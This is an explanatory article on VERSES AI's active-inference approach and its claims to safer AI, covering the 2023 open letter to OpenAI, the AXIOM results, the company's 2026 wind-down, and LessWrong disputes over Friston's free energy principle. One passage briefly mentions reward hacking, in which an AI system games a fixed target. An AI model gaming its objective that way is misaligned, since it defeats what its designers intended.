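# How AI alignment researchers have received VERSES AI and active inference

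## Active inference and why it was proposed as a route to safe AI

Active inference is a theory of agents that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain. An agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and uses closely related calculations to update its beliefs and choose its actions. VERSES AI, a Vancouver company where Friston was chief scientist, built software on active inference. In a white paper and an open letter, it presented the approach as a safer route to general AI than the one most of the industry was taking. VERSES described its main product, Genius, as an "agentic enterprise intelligence platform", meaning software that helps a business make predictions and decisions in its own field when information is incomplete. In a release of 18 June, VERSES (2026) announced that it intended to discontinue its AI research and development and pursue other business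 opportunities.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is difficult partly because designers have to turn an intention into something a machine can optimise, and a capable optimiser may do very well on the stated target without doing what they intended. Much of the public argument about this problem has taken place on LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, where researchers and amateurs post essays and criticise them in the comments. Its sister site for more technical work, the Alignment Forum, is open to all readers, but only members can post directly.

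People on these forums have written a lot about Friston's theory but little about VERSES AI. Their opinion of one should not be taken as their opinion of the other. The theory also has two layers that are easy to confuse.

### The free energy principle

The lower layer is the free energy principle, Friston's mathematical claim that anything that persists as a distinct thing can be described as if it minimised a quantity called variational free energy. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) asks, "if things exist, what must they do?" Many theories in biology address the reverse question of what a thing must do in order to exist.

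Friston and colleagues first need a criterion for what counts as a thing, and they use a statistical one, the Markov blanket. This is a set of variables that forms a boundary between inside and outside, such that anyone who knows its state learns nothing more about the inside by observing the outside. The blanket has sensory states, through which the outside influences the inside, and active states, through which the inside influences the outside. For a single-celled organism, they take the cell surface as the sensory states, the actin filaments just beneath it as the active states, and the cell's interior as the internal states.

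A thing also has to last for a while. Mathematically, this means it keeps returning to certain characteristic states, as a living human body keeps returning to about 37°C. The surprise of a state, in the technical sense used here, is the negative logarithm of its probability, so a state that almost never occurs has high surprise and one that is certain to occur has none. A thing that persists therefore tends, more or less by definition, towards states of low surprise.

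The inside has no direct contact with the outside, only with the blanket. This is where a generative model comes in: a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world produce what the agent observes. To work out exactly how surprising an observation is under such a model, one would have to add up every hidden cause that might have produced it, and for any realistic model there are too many. Variational free energy is a computable upper bound on that surprise:

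F = surprise + KL[current belief || Bayesian belief]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so F is never less than the surprise. "Belief" here means a probability distribution over hidden states. Neither term on the right is easy to compute alone, but the difficult parts cancel, so one can calculate F from the current belief and the generative model.

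Suppose that in an agent's model a heater runs 80% of the time, and the room is warm 90% of the time when the heater is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Cold then has a probability of 26% and a surprise of 1.35. If the agent observes cold but keeps its 80% belief that the heater is on, its free energy is 1.86. If it lowers that belief to 31%, the probability given by Bayes' rule, free energy falls to 1.35. It can go no lower for this observation, because the surprise of cold is the lower bound. The agent could reduce free energy further only by observing warmth, which has a surprise of 0.30.

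Friston and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, the internal and active states of anything with a suitable Markov blanket move as if they were reducing free energy in this way. They say the principle describes things they have defined in a particular way, and that as mathematics it is not falsifiable. They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which a physicist can use to simulate the flight of a particular ball but which does not tell anyone how to throw one. Scientists get a testable theory only when they commit to a particular generative model for a particular creature or machine.

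### From the principle to an agent

Active inference is the upper layer, which adds beliefs about the future and a rule for choosing actions. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) describes how to build an active inference agent. The engineer gives the agent a generative model of its environment. The agent fits this model to its observations by minimising variational free energy, and selects actions that minimise a second quantity, expected free energy.

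Jan Kulveit, who leads the Alignment of Complex Systems research group and is one of the few alignment researchers to have worked with the theory, has illustrated the intuition behind using one framework for both perception and action. In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he asked the podcast host Daniel Filan to imagine a person who predicts that in a few seconds they will be holding a cup of tea. Their hand is empty, so the prediction is wrong. They can either correct the prediction or make it true by picking up the cup. Kulveit regards the idea that brains constantly predict their sensory input as fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists, and the claim that the same equations guide action as more contested.

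An active inference system needs some way to determine which predictions it revises and which it acts to fulfil. Without one, Kulveit said, it would explore a little and then mostly try to make its environment more predictable. The original literature solves this with "fixed priors", a term Kulveit considers unfortunate. For example, evolution has fixed people's expectation of being warm, so when a person's body temperature drops, the mismatch persists until they do something about it, such as putting on a sweater.

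Engineers write the fixed part down explicitly. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (van Oostrum, Langer and Ay, 2024) presents a generative model with three components: the probabilities of the starting states, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and the probabilities of each observation in each state. The designer also supplies the agent's prior preferences, as a separate distribution over future observations. At every step, the agent considers possible sequences of actions, predicts what it would observe under each, scores them, and samples one, with better-scoring sequences more likely to be chosen. It carries out the first action, discards the rest, takes in the new observation and starts again.

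A reader can accept the free energy principle as mathematics and still doubt that active inference is a good account of brains or a good way to build machines. An engineer can also run the active inference algorithm without any view on what all persisting things have in common. Much of the later argument on LessWrong depends on whether a critic is attacking the principle or active inference.

### How the agent scores a plan

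The score is the expected free energy, G, and lower is better. Van Oostrum and colleagues give this as one of its standard forms:

G(plan) = KL[predicted outcomes || preferred outcomes] + expected ambiguity

The predicted outcomes are the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to future observations if the agent follows the plan. The preferred outcomes are its prior preferences. The divergence between the two is called risk. Expected ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be about the observations if it knew the hidden state of the world, averaged over the states it expects to reach. A thermometer that gives random readings is highly ambiguous, so a plan that relies on it scores worse. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) uses the same two terms for a simulated agent that looks for food. Observations at a food source are fully informative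 about the hidden state of the food, so the ambiguity term alone draws the agent there.

The details vary between formulations. *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) describes versions with preferences over hidden states instead of observations, and adds a novelty term that rewards an agent for learning how states produce observations.

Van Oostrum and colleagues also write G as the expected surprise of the outcomes, measured against the preferences, minus the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. Their worked example is a T-shaped maze with a reward in one arm and a loss in the other. The agent does not know which arm is which, but it can find out from a cue elsewhere in the maze. Looking at the cue brings no reward, but it resolves a fifty-fifty uncertainty, which contributes ln 2, or about 0.69, to the information term. An active inference agent's score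 therefore includes a reason to explore, whereas many reinforcement learning systems, which learn by trial and error to obtain as much reward as possible, rely on a separate exploration bonus.

The rearrangement also shows that expected free energy, G, differs in kind from variational free energy. Variational free energy adds a non-negative term to surprise, so it is at least as large as surprise, whereas expected free energy subtracts such a term from expected surprise, so it is at most as large as expected surprise. An agent that minimises G is therefore doing more than applying the variational free energy calculation to the future.

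The difference from maximising a score is clearest when there is no ambiguity. Suppose an agent prefers "warm" with probability 0.9 and "cold" with probability 0.1. Plan A yields warm 90% of the time, so its predicted outcomes match the preferences exactly and G = 0. Plan B yields warm every time, so G = ln(1/0.9), or about 0.105. The agent picks A because its G is lower, even though B always yields the outcome it prefers more.

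An agent with the same preferences could instead maximise the expected logarithm of the preference for whatever happens. Plan A scores about −0.325 and plan B about −0.105, so this agent picks B. Matching a distribution and maximising a score are different goals even with identical preferences, and the two agents differ here only because the divergence includes a term for the spread of plan A's outcomes and the score does not.

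The example's result depends on how the agent chooses. If it samples its plans, as van Oostrum and colleagues describe, a gap of 0.105 means it would choose A only about 53% of the time. In Da Costa and colleagues' standard scheme, the agent takes the most probable action, so it would choose A every time.

Second, the designer chooses the preferences. If the preference for warm rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the result flips, with G at about 0.145 for plan A and 0.010 for plan B. The switch happens at roughly 0.963. Da Costa and colleagues prove the general version. They turn a reward function into a preference distribution, with a parameter that controls how sharply it favours the most rewarding states. As that parameter grows without limit, the plan with the lowest expected free energy also maximises expected reward, and if several plans tie on expected reward, it is the one that keeps the most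 options open. The standard scheme achieves the best possible reward only when planning a single step ahead, but a recursive variant called sophisticated inference does so over any finite number of steps. Reward maximisation is therefore a limiting case of active inference, and how close an agent comes to it depends on the preferences its designer chose.

### The link to safety

Kulveit told Filan that researchers would have a better chance of solving alignment with something like a "physics of intelligent systems" than with a collection of heuristics and practical experience. He is sympathetic to active inference as an attempt at such a physics, and his interest in it does not depend on any product.

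Supporters base the case for building AI this way on three properties of the agents. First, the agent's beliefs are explicit. Its generative model consists of stated probabilities about states, transitions and observations, so an engineer could in principle read what the agent expects and why it ranked one plan above another. VERSES argued that active inference "naturally lends itself to transparency" and that Bayesian reasoning makes decisions easier to predict and audit. Second, the agent represents its own uncertainty, and it scores plans both on how well they meet its preferences and on how much it would learn, so it has a reason to find out more before it commits itself. Third, the designer specifies preferences over outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning uses a reward to maximise. Supporters think such an agent can reach its target and stop, as the agent in the example settles for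 being warm nine times in ten.

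## What VERSES claimed and how people responded

VERSES set out its plan for AI in December 2022, a year before it approached OpenAI. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, a white paper by Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022), proposed a decade of research towards "shared intelligence", a network in which people and machines make sense of the world together. Each machine would be an active inference agent with a model of its own part of the world, and the agents would exchange beliefs. For example, a road sensor that calculated a high probability that a bridge was closed could send that probability to a delivery van, which would combine it with its own prior estimate.

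Machines from different makers can do this only if they describe the world the same way. VERSES and its nonprofit arm, the Spatial Web Foundation, therefore developed a common modelling language and gave it to the IEEE, an engineering association that sets technical standards. The company compared the language to the standards that let someone plug in a phone anywhere on the North American power grid.

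### The safety case

VERSES's boldest safety claim is in its *R&D Overview*, a page on its website that lists "intrinsic safety" among the features of its approach. VERSES explains the claim there in one sentence, saying that agents built on the principles of alignment, ethics, empathy and inclusivity "maximize safety at all levels". It named no mechanism in that sentence, but it gave some arguments elsewhere on the page and in *The Science and Standards Behind the Breakthrough*, a longer post defending its letter to OpenAI.

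A homeostatic system acts to keep some quantity within a range, as a body does with its temperature. VERSES argued that homeostatic objectives are "intrinsically self-limiting", whereas a reward maximiser can in principle always pursue more reward. The company also thought these objectives might avoid reward hacking, in which a system games a fixed target, because what counts as homeostasis for an active inference agent is part of its generative model, which can change over time.

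These two advantages are in tension. A limit is reassuring if the designers chose it and it stays fixed. If the agent can change the limit as it learns, the designers need a way to ensure that the new limit is acceptable to them, and VERSES did not describe one. The limit also depends on how sharp the designers make the agent's preferences, since Da Costa and colleagues proved that an active inference agent with sharp enough preferences becomes a reward maximiser.

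VERSES made a more concrete case about transparency. It proposed building large models from small ones whose variables carry explicit labels, so that an auditor could inspect each part's beliefs and its contribution to a decision. Nobody can read a large language model's beliefs from its parameters this way. But the company wrote that the computational power of its approach comes from letting the small models "interact and assemble according to task demands". An auditor who understands every part may still be unable to predict what a large, changing assembly of them will do.

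The remaining argument is that agents which model one another will treat one another, and people, better. It rests on a roadmap with five stages:

- S0, systemic intelligence: present-day AI, which maps inputs to outputs.
- S1, sentient intelligence: agents that plan using beliefs about what their actions will lead them to sense.
- S2, sophisticated intelligence: agents that also consider what they would come to believe after acting. VERSES equates this stage with artificial general intelligence (AGI).
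- S3, sympathetic intelligence: agents that can take the perspective of their users and of other agents.
- S4, shared intelligence: the collective that forms when such agents and people work together, roughly the company's version of superintelligence.

VERSES expected agents at S3 to be considerate towards people because they could see things from a human point of view. That doesn't follow, since a competent fraudster also understands how things look to the victim. The company's roadmap also awkwardly places general intelligence at S2, one stage before the ability that is supposed to make the agents considerate.

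In the overview and the post, VERSES offered arguments from the design of the agents but reported no safety experiment. The argument about transparency is the easiest to check, because an outsider could try to read a finished system.

### The letter to OpenAI

On 19 December 2023, VERSES ran a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* titled *An Open Letter to the Board of Directors at OpenAI*, signed by its chief executive, Gabriel René. The company also put up a billboard outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. It read "Got AGI? Would you like to?", according to DailyAI's *VERSES claims AGI breakthrough in open letter to OpenAI* (2023).

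René opened with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That November, Altman had told an audience at Cambridge University that "we need another breakthrough" to reach AGI, and that he did not think teaching a language model to clone human behaviour and text would get there. René then quoted the assist clause in OpenAI's charter, which commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first, and to start helping it. "We believe VERSES qualifies for your assistance," he wrote.

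He cited a "significant internal breakthrough" that he said made active inference practical at scale. He said the resulting agents were "matching and often surpassing the performance of state-of-the-art deep learning" with orders of magnitude less data, but gave no figures. Wright (2023), in *Claiming 'significant breakthrough,' AI company seeks support from OpenAI*, noted the lack of technical detail the same day.

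VERSES (2023) was more careful in its press release, writing that its agents "may soon be able to match and surpass" the leading deep learning systems. VERSES therefore told the newspaper's readers that its agents already matched the state of the art, and told investors on the same day that they might do so soon. It also warned investors that the evidence for its claims might turn out to be inaccurate. Listed companies routinely publish such warnings, so the change in the main claim matters more.

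In the follow-up post, VERSES defined the breakthrough as "the development of active inference at scale". Many machine learning researchers doubted that anyone could make Bayesian methods fast enough on large models to compete with neural networks. VERSES said it was doing so without backpropagation or gradient descent, the standard methods for training those networks. It reported "promising preliminary results", but said that much of the work was still in progress and that it would publish over the following year. As a demonstration of the principles, it cited an experiment in which living brain tissue learned to play the video game Pong. That experiment is little evidence that software can do the same at scale.

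In the post, "breakthrough" means something closer to a bet that active inference, once mature, would supply what Altman had said was missing. A reader of the letter would probably have taken the word to mean a result already achieved.

René's letter left out the example OpenAI's charter gives of a typical trigger for the assist clause, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". He invited OpenAI to evaluate the work before deciding anything, but neither he nor the follow-up post gave a probability or a date for AGI. He described the company as "still in the early stages of our development", and the post ends with VERSES "just getting started". That falls well short of OpenAI's example, although the example is not a strict rule, since OpenAI said it would settle the details case by case.

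VERSES's aims also did not match the clause, which is about a project that is close to building AGI. In the same post, VERSES said AI research should not aspire to AGI if that meant one central system that people could redeploy in any context, and named shared intelligence as the better goal.

### Who responded

DailyAI reported the day after the advertisement that neither OpenAI nor Altman had commented.

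There is very little response from alignment researchers to report. One web search for VERSES and LessWrong found no discussion of the company on LessWrong. The search did not separately cover the EA Forum, where people in the effective altruism movement discuss AI risk, or two widely read newsletters, Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten and Zvi Mowshowitz's. Jeff Beck, a researcher whom VERSES's scientists later thanked for discussions of their work, has commented on LessWrong, but his comments are part of the debate over active inference as an alignment proposal. Alignment researchers may have dismissed the letter, not seen it, or found no method in it to assess, so the lack of discussion does not show what they thought of it.

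The reactions that do exist come from outside the alignment community. In *VERSES Declares Path to AGI, Now What?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, most commenters suspected a publicity stunt. One wrote that a company close to AGI would show a product demo instead of buying an advertisement. Another looked into the method and found Bayesian mathematics from the eighteenth century, which they called "cool but computationally expensive". This fairly described the obstacle VERSES said it had overcome, but it wasn't evidence that the company had failed to do so.

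A minority wanted OpenAI to take a look. One commenter agreed that VERSES was very unlikely to have AGI, but pointed out that scientists of Friston's standing rarely made such an offer and that an hour-long pitch would be a small burden for OpenAI. Another replied that this would set a precedent. The original poster had already seen this problem, since the clause gives any company that thinks it has a route to AGI a reason to announce it loudly.

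Members of Ontolog, a mailing list about formal knowledge representation, were more divided. Sowa (2023), in *More about Dr. Karl Firston, Chief Scientist at Verses AI*, liked the emphasis on neuroscience and thought the direction more promising than anything at OpenAI or Google. But Sowa, who had spent thirty years in research and development at IBM, noticed that none of Friston's listed publications described an implementation. At first he assumed that a company would not buy a full page in *The New York Times* without a prototype. The next day he wrote that he would not defend the company's claims until it produced software that supported them.

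Ricardo Sanz, who heads the Autonomous Systems Laboratory at the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid, replied to Sowa. He said Friston's work was "ok", describing it as a mixture of neuroscience, statistics and optimal control, but called the VERSES narrative "classic bullshit".

Both groups mostly argued about whether VERSES had the capabilities it advertised. They paid much less attention to whether its agents would be safe, even though the assist clause requires a project to be aligned and safety-conscious as well as close to AGI.

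People concerned with AI safety did care about the clause itself. In 2025 a group of former OpenAI employees and independent experts asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit company. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*, they feared losing safeguards including the stop-and-assist commitment, which the new company might not honour. Their objection concerned OpenAI's promise to the public and has no bearing on whether VERSES deserved help.

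### Mastermind and AXIOM

VERSES later published results from testing its product Genius against language models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek at Mastermind, a game in which a player works out a hidden sequence of colours from clues about earlier guesses. VERSES's *Featured Content* page still advertises Genius's win over DeepSeek's R1 model.

Mastermind suits a Bayesian program well. The classic version has six colours and four positions, which gives 1,296 possible codes. A short conventional program can list them all, cross out those that each clue excludes, and choose its next guess from the rest. A language model has to eliminate codes by reasoning in text, which is slower and more prone to error. Many ordinary programs would have won, as Genius did. Its win shows that purpose-built inference beats a general language model at a small, fully specified logic puzzle.

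AXIOM, a system that learns to play simple video games, is more substantial evidence. Its only input is the pixels on the screen, from which it has to learn what the objects are and how they behave. It uses mixture models, which treat each observation as coming from one of several simple components. AXIOM adds components when the existing ones can't account for what is happening in the game.

*AXIOM* (2025) reports tests of a system of the same name on Gameworld 10k, a benchmark that allows an agent 10,000 steps of interaction. The system learned from less experience than the deep reinforcement learning systems in the comparison, both those that learn a model of the game and those that don't. It used no neural networks, no gradient-based training and no replay buffer, the store of past experience on which many deep reinforcement learning systems repeatedly retrain.

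The company's announcement, carried by Stockwatch (2025), gives figures against DreamerV3, a well-known reinforcement learning system that trains a neural network to model its environment:

| Measure | AXIOM | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised score | 77 | 48 |
| Steps needed to learn | 3,175 | 24,207 |
| Running time on a graphics processor | about 10 minutes | about 370 minutes |
| Estimated computing cost | $0.66 | $25.54 |
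| Parameters | 950,000 | 420 million |

VERSES summarised the cost figures as "12 times cheaper", but $25.54 is about 39 times $0.66, so either the summary or one of the prices is wrong. The step counts matter more, because DreamerV3 needed over 24,000 steps to learn, more than twice what Gameworld 10k allows. The benchmark therefore favours systems that learn quickly, as AXIOM is designed to do, and doesn't show which system would play better after long training.

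In 2023 VERSES promised agents that could match deep learning, particularly in how little data they needed, without its usual training methods, and AXIOM did this on these games. The games are a narrow test of that promise, though. VERSES had said it would take on Atari 100k, an established benchmark of Atari games, and it later publicised some work on Atari, but its main AXIOM results came from simple games with a tenth as many steps. DailyAI had also understood the open letter as a claim to beat GPT-4 and Gemini, whereas the paper compared AXIOM with systems for learning games.

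The outside reactions that VERSES relayed were friendly. VERSES (2025) publicised coverage in *WIRED* and *Popular Mechanics*. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, discussed the approach with Friston at the International Workshop on Active Inference. In a newsletter, VERSES quoted him complaining that much of the field has "a violent aversion" to building in innate structure and crediting the company for not sharing it. His praise was for this design choice and does not verify the company's results.

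None of this tests the safety case. In a video game, the designers want the agent to score highly, so its target hardly differs from their intention. The agent has no user to mislead and nothing outside the game to damage. The researchers describe AXIOM's world models as interpretable, which is the closest link to safety. That supports the transparency argument for a model of a few objects moving around a screen, but a model of a supply chain or a city would be much harder to audit.

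### The company in 2026

By the end of 2025, two years after the letter, VERSES had almost run out of money. Its *Form 10-Q* (2025) covers the quarter to 31 December. According to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Q3 2026 earnings summary*, the company had a net loss of $5.48 million that quarter and ended it with $67,954 in cash. Gross profit was $125,380 at a 30% margin, which implies revenue of roughly $420,000. There was substantial doubt that the company could keep operating without new capital.

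In January VERSES cut its headcount by about half (VERSES, 2026). In February it announced that René and his co-founder Dan Mapes had resigned for personal reasons, and that David Scott, a director since the previous October, would be interim chief executive. That month VERSES was focusing on financial services and applying AXIOM to a new benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, according to Quartr's *VERSES (VERS) Status update summary* (2026).

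Scott spent four months looking for investors, a merger partner or a buyer for the company's assets, but closed no deal. When VERSES announced in June that it would end its AI work, its board cited limited capital, the state of the product and the time it would take to earn revenue. Friston resigned as chief scientist. The chief operating officer and the chief technology officer also left, after disagreements with the board over issues that included unpaid wages. The next day the Cboe Canada exchange suspended trading in VERSES shares and began to review the company's listing. Stockwatch's *Verses AI suspended by Cboe* (2026) gives the company's market value as C$3.7 million, down from about C$147 million a year earlier.

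VERSES's business failure is weak evidence about active inference. Companies with sound technology run out of money, and VERSES was trying to sell an unfamiliar method while most customers and investors were interested in language models. Because the business failed, the company is no longer developing the agents it described in 2023 and is unlikely to run the safety tests that its case lacked.

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark VERSES had been working on, had looked like a good opportunity for an approach such as AXIOM. ARC Prize (2026) launched it on 25 March. It consists of small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so players have to explore to learn the rules. Diginomica, a technology news site, reported that month on Friston's hopes for it as a test that language models fail. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that, at the time, humans scored 100%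 and the leading models under 1%.

By November 2026 that gap had largely closed. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard test setup and 100%, verified by ARC Prize, on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. Supporters of active inference can therefore no longer cite ARC-AGI-3 as a test that language models fail, though AXIOM's results on Gameworld 10k do not depend on it.

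## The dispute over the free energy principle on LessWrong

LessWrong users were arguing about Friston's free energy principle years before VERSES wrote to OpenAI. In 2018 the blogger Scott Alexander published "God Help Us, Let's Try to Understand Friston on Free Energy", and commenters debated whether the idea had any substance. One had questioned Friston after a guest lecture and then spent days applying his papers to a multi-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. They found few worked examples and inconsistent notation, and were leaning towards "the emperor has no clothes". A more sympathetic reader replied that the principle was closer to a language for writing models than to a single model. Someone who had presented the theory at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment group, reported that everyone there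 was as confused as Alexander.

The commenters also discussed the dark room problem. If an agent minimises surprise, why doesn't it find a dark, quiet room and stay there? Friston answered that it would eventually become dehydrated or short of blood sugar, and those states are surprising for a living creature. One commenter objected that this describes people who want to stay in bed and get up only grudgingly, and most people aren't like that.

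Worked examples now exist, including van Oostrum and colleagues' maze. The doubts about whether the theory is useful have lasted longer.

### What Byrnes objects to

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher with a background in physics, set out his doubts in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* (2023, last revised in June 2026), which he calls a rant. He objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, down to the brainstem circuit that regulates heart rate. But he agrees that the human cortex, working with the thalamus, has a generative model that predicts sensory input and learns from its errors. He also thinks the cortex interprets this input in a way that loosely resembles Bayesian inference, and he has no objection if a neuroscientist's calculations about this include a term called variational free energy.

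Byrnes says his knowledge comes mainly from five books for general readers or philosophers, by Andy Clark, Jakob Hohwy, Mark Solms, Lisa Feldman Barrett and Anil Seth, plus some papers and blog posts. His post is therefore better evidence about how supporters explain the brain than about how engineers build active inference agents.

Roman Leventov, an independent researcher who writes about active inference and alignment, answered Byrnes section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (2023). Much of the argument continued in the comments.

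### A tautology has to earn its place

Byrnes and Friston agree that the free energy principle is unfalsifiable. This is not a criticism in itself, since every proven theorem is a tautology in the same sense. But anyone may ignore the principle, because whatever follows from it also follows from its premises, which Byrnes summarises as homeostasis and bodily integrity. The principle is therefore worth using only if it makes something easier to work out.

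Some mathematical truths are hard to avoid when solving problems. One is Noether's theorem, which states that every symmetry in the laws of physics comes with a conserved quantity. A physicist could prove without it that a molecule floating undisturbed in space keeps its angular momentum, but would more or less prove the theorem along the way. Other mathematical truths are trivia that never come up unless someone raises them. Byrnes places the free energy principle in this second group because he has "yet to see any concrete algorithmic claim about the brain" that the principle made easier to discuss.

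One commenter objected that this argument would also count against Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general formulation of physics that is also nearly a tautology. It applies to both atoms and stars and makes some simple problems harder, yet physicists would not give it up. Byrnes replied that Hamiltonian mechanics passes his test because physicists keep encountering it when they do quantum mechanics or look for conserved quantities. He added that nobody claims stars burn hydrogen because of Hamiltonian mechanics, since that is a particular fact about stars. He thinks Friston's supporters make this kind of mistake when they write that an organism learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy. An organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings would have nothing to learn and no machinery for learning, but the principle would still apply to it.

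This argument works against anyone who tries to derive facts about brains from the principle alone. Leventov largely agrees. He wrote that the principle is not a theory of agency because it covers only beliefs about the present. He sees active inference as inspired by the principle rather than derived from it, and says the literature "papers over" the step between them.

Jeff Beck defended the tautology as a definition. He argued that researchers need a precise account of what an agent is to explain how matter can hold beliefs, and that intuitive accounts can hide contradictions, as Russell's paradox showed in early set theory. Byrnes was not persuaded, arguing that if he understands a robot's algorithm, he can predict what the robot will do without deciding whether it has beliefs. He also doubted that the principle would yield a definition that counts him as an agent but excludes rocks and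 flames. Another LessWrong post, *Understanding agency through Markov blankets*, likewise argues that a rock has a reasonably clear boundary but cannot sensibly be called an agent.

### Thermostats and lizards

Byrnes's next argument, about convenience, uses the example of an old-fashioned thermostat, in which a metal coil moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. In the language of active inference, the system "predicts" a constant temperature and the heater makes the prediction come true. Byrnes asks what happens if the coil is sticky, if two thermostats control one heater through an AND gate or an OR gate, or if the heater can switch on only once an hour.

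Someone who thinks of the thermostat as a feedback controller can answer the quiz quickly. A sticky coil switches the heater late in both directions, so the temperature swings more widely. With two thermostats joined by an AND gate, the heater runs only when both call for heat, so the room follows the lower setting. With an OR gate, it follows the higher one. A heater limited to one start an hour lets the room get too cold while it waits. Someone using active inference would have to write down a probabilistic model for each case and derive its behaviour. Byrnes bets that even researchers who have published such derivations would answer the quiz by thinking about feedback control.

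When Byrnes pressed him, Leventov agreed that calling a thermostat an active inference agent is unhelpful, but denied that it is incorrect. He compared it to calling a group in algebra a semigroup, which is correct because every group meets the looser definition of a semigroup. In his view, active inference strictly generalises feedback control in the same way. He may be right, but a looser definition is also less informative about any particular case, which was Byrnes's complaint.

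The lizard in Byrnes's second example moves to warm spots when it is cold and to cool spots when it is hot. Byrnes stipulates that its brain runs a reinforcement learning algorithm, and in the June 2026 revision he specifies PPO, a textbook algorithm. Leventov, who had missed the stipulation, first replied that treating the lizard as a reinforcement learner was no more justified than treating it as an active inference agent, and that scientists should test which description predicts its behaviour better. Once Byrnes pointed out the stipulation, Leventov accepted that the description of the actual algorithm is more precise, and defended active inference as a "birds-eye view" that supplies general concepts of agency.

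Leventov wrote that alignment researchers need concepts that don't depend on an AI's design, because nobody knows what design the first general AI will have. "Reward" has a clear meaning for a reinforcement learner but not for every system that acts like an agent. In active inference, a goal is a belief about the future. Byrnes prefers to describe each part of a system by what it does. For example, a shoulder has a ball-and-socket joint and a kidney filters blood, and he sees no need for one theory that covers both.

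Leventov's position is more plausible for an unknown future system than for a thermostat, but he gave no example of the general concepts predicting something that a description of the algorithm would have missed. He also thinks active inference is "doomed" as a fully general theory of agency, because it assumes that an agent can combine all its beliefs into one coherent probability distribution, which he thinks most cognitive systems can't do. He compared active inference to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful despite being wrong in general.

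### Learning, acting and wanting

Friston's supporters often present perception and action as two ways of reducing the same error, as in Kulveit's example of the cup of tea. Byrnes argues that a brain needs different learning algorithms for the two. If you expect a ball to stop dead and it bounces, you see what you should have predicted and can correct your model directly. But if you choose an action and it goes badly, you don't find out which other action would have gone well, so you have to learn that by trial and error.

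Leventov agreed that the two are almost always implemented separately, but thought it was also useful to study them together. He compared them to a generative adversarial network, in which two neural networks train against each other and an engineer has to understand the two together. He also cited Seth's argument that perception exists to guide action.

An agent with a good model can avoid part of Byrnes's problem by simulating actions it has not tried, as active inference agents do when they score plans. But those agents use one kind of free energy to plan and another to update beliefs, so their design separates what supporters present as one process.

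In December 2024 Byrnes added a simpler objection. People can want things they don't expect, such as winning a lottery, and expect things they don't want, such as a painful visit to the dentist. He thinks this contradicts the foundation of active inference, and says he has never seen a sensible answer.

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, by Champion, Bowman and colleagues, provides most of an answer, though it was not written as a reply to him. It separates the agent's forecast of what will happen from its target, the distribution of outcomes it prefers, and criticises older papers whose notation blurred the two. An agent built this way can forecast cold while preferring warmth. But if the target is not a forecast, calling a goal a "prediction" is misleading, and much of the appeal of explaining perception and action with one idea is lost.

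### The neurons that played Pong

Leventov offered DishBrain, the Pong experiment that VERSES also cited, as a case where active inference might be the easiest explanation. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues grew mouse or human neurons on a chip that could stimulate them and record their activity (*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, 2022). Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position, and the activity of two groups of neurons moved the paddle up or down. The culture received four seconds of random pulses at 150 millivolts after a miss, and a tenth of a second of regular pulses at 75 millivolts after a hit. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to avoid unpredictable input, they should learn to hit the ball.

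The main comparison covered 399 sessions of up to 20 minutes. Kagan and colleagues compared the average rally, meaning the number of hits before a miss, in the first 5 minutes with the average in the last 15. Only cultures that received information about the ball improved, unlike chips without cells, cultures without that information and a simulation driven by random noise. The t-statistic for the improvement was 6.15 for mouse cells and 10.44 for human cells. Dividing each by the square root of the number of sessions gives rough standardised effects of 0.6 and 0.9, moderate to large relative to the variation between sessions.

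Those figures do not show how well the cultures played. A commenter on Leventov's post estimated from the charts that the cultures averaged about one hit per rally and did only slightly better later in the session. The commenter also said the paddle seemed to cover almost half the screen. If that reading was right, the commenter said, the experiment was a failure and the paper was "statistical spin". Leventov replied that he had only skimmed the paper beyond its abstract and trusted its results.

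The paper gives further reasons for caution:

- The 239 sessions with playing neurons came from only 20 cultures. The reported p-values are far too small for a test with one data point per culture, so repeated sessions with the same cells must have counted as separate evidence.
- The human cells began significantly worse than the empty chips and the simulation, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start.
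- The cultures seemed to learn the game afresh each session.

Byrnes later said he believed the neurons had not learned Pong, and suspected p-hacking and cherry-picking. He linked to a published criticism but accepted another commenter's point that it disputed the use of words such as "sentience" and did not analyse the data.

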